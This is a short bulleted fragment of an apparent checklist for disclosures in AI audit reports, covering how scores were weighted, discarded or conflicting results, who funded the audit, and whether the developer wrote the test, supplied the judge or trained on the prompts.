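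- the weights behind any total, when the auditor chose them, and the ranking under other weights
- results that disagree, including those from measures the auditor dropped
- who paid for the audit, and whether the developer wrote the test, supplied the judge or trained on the prompts
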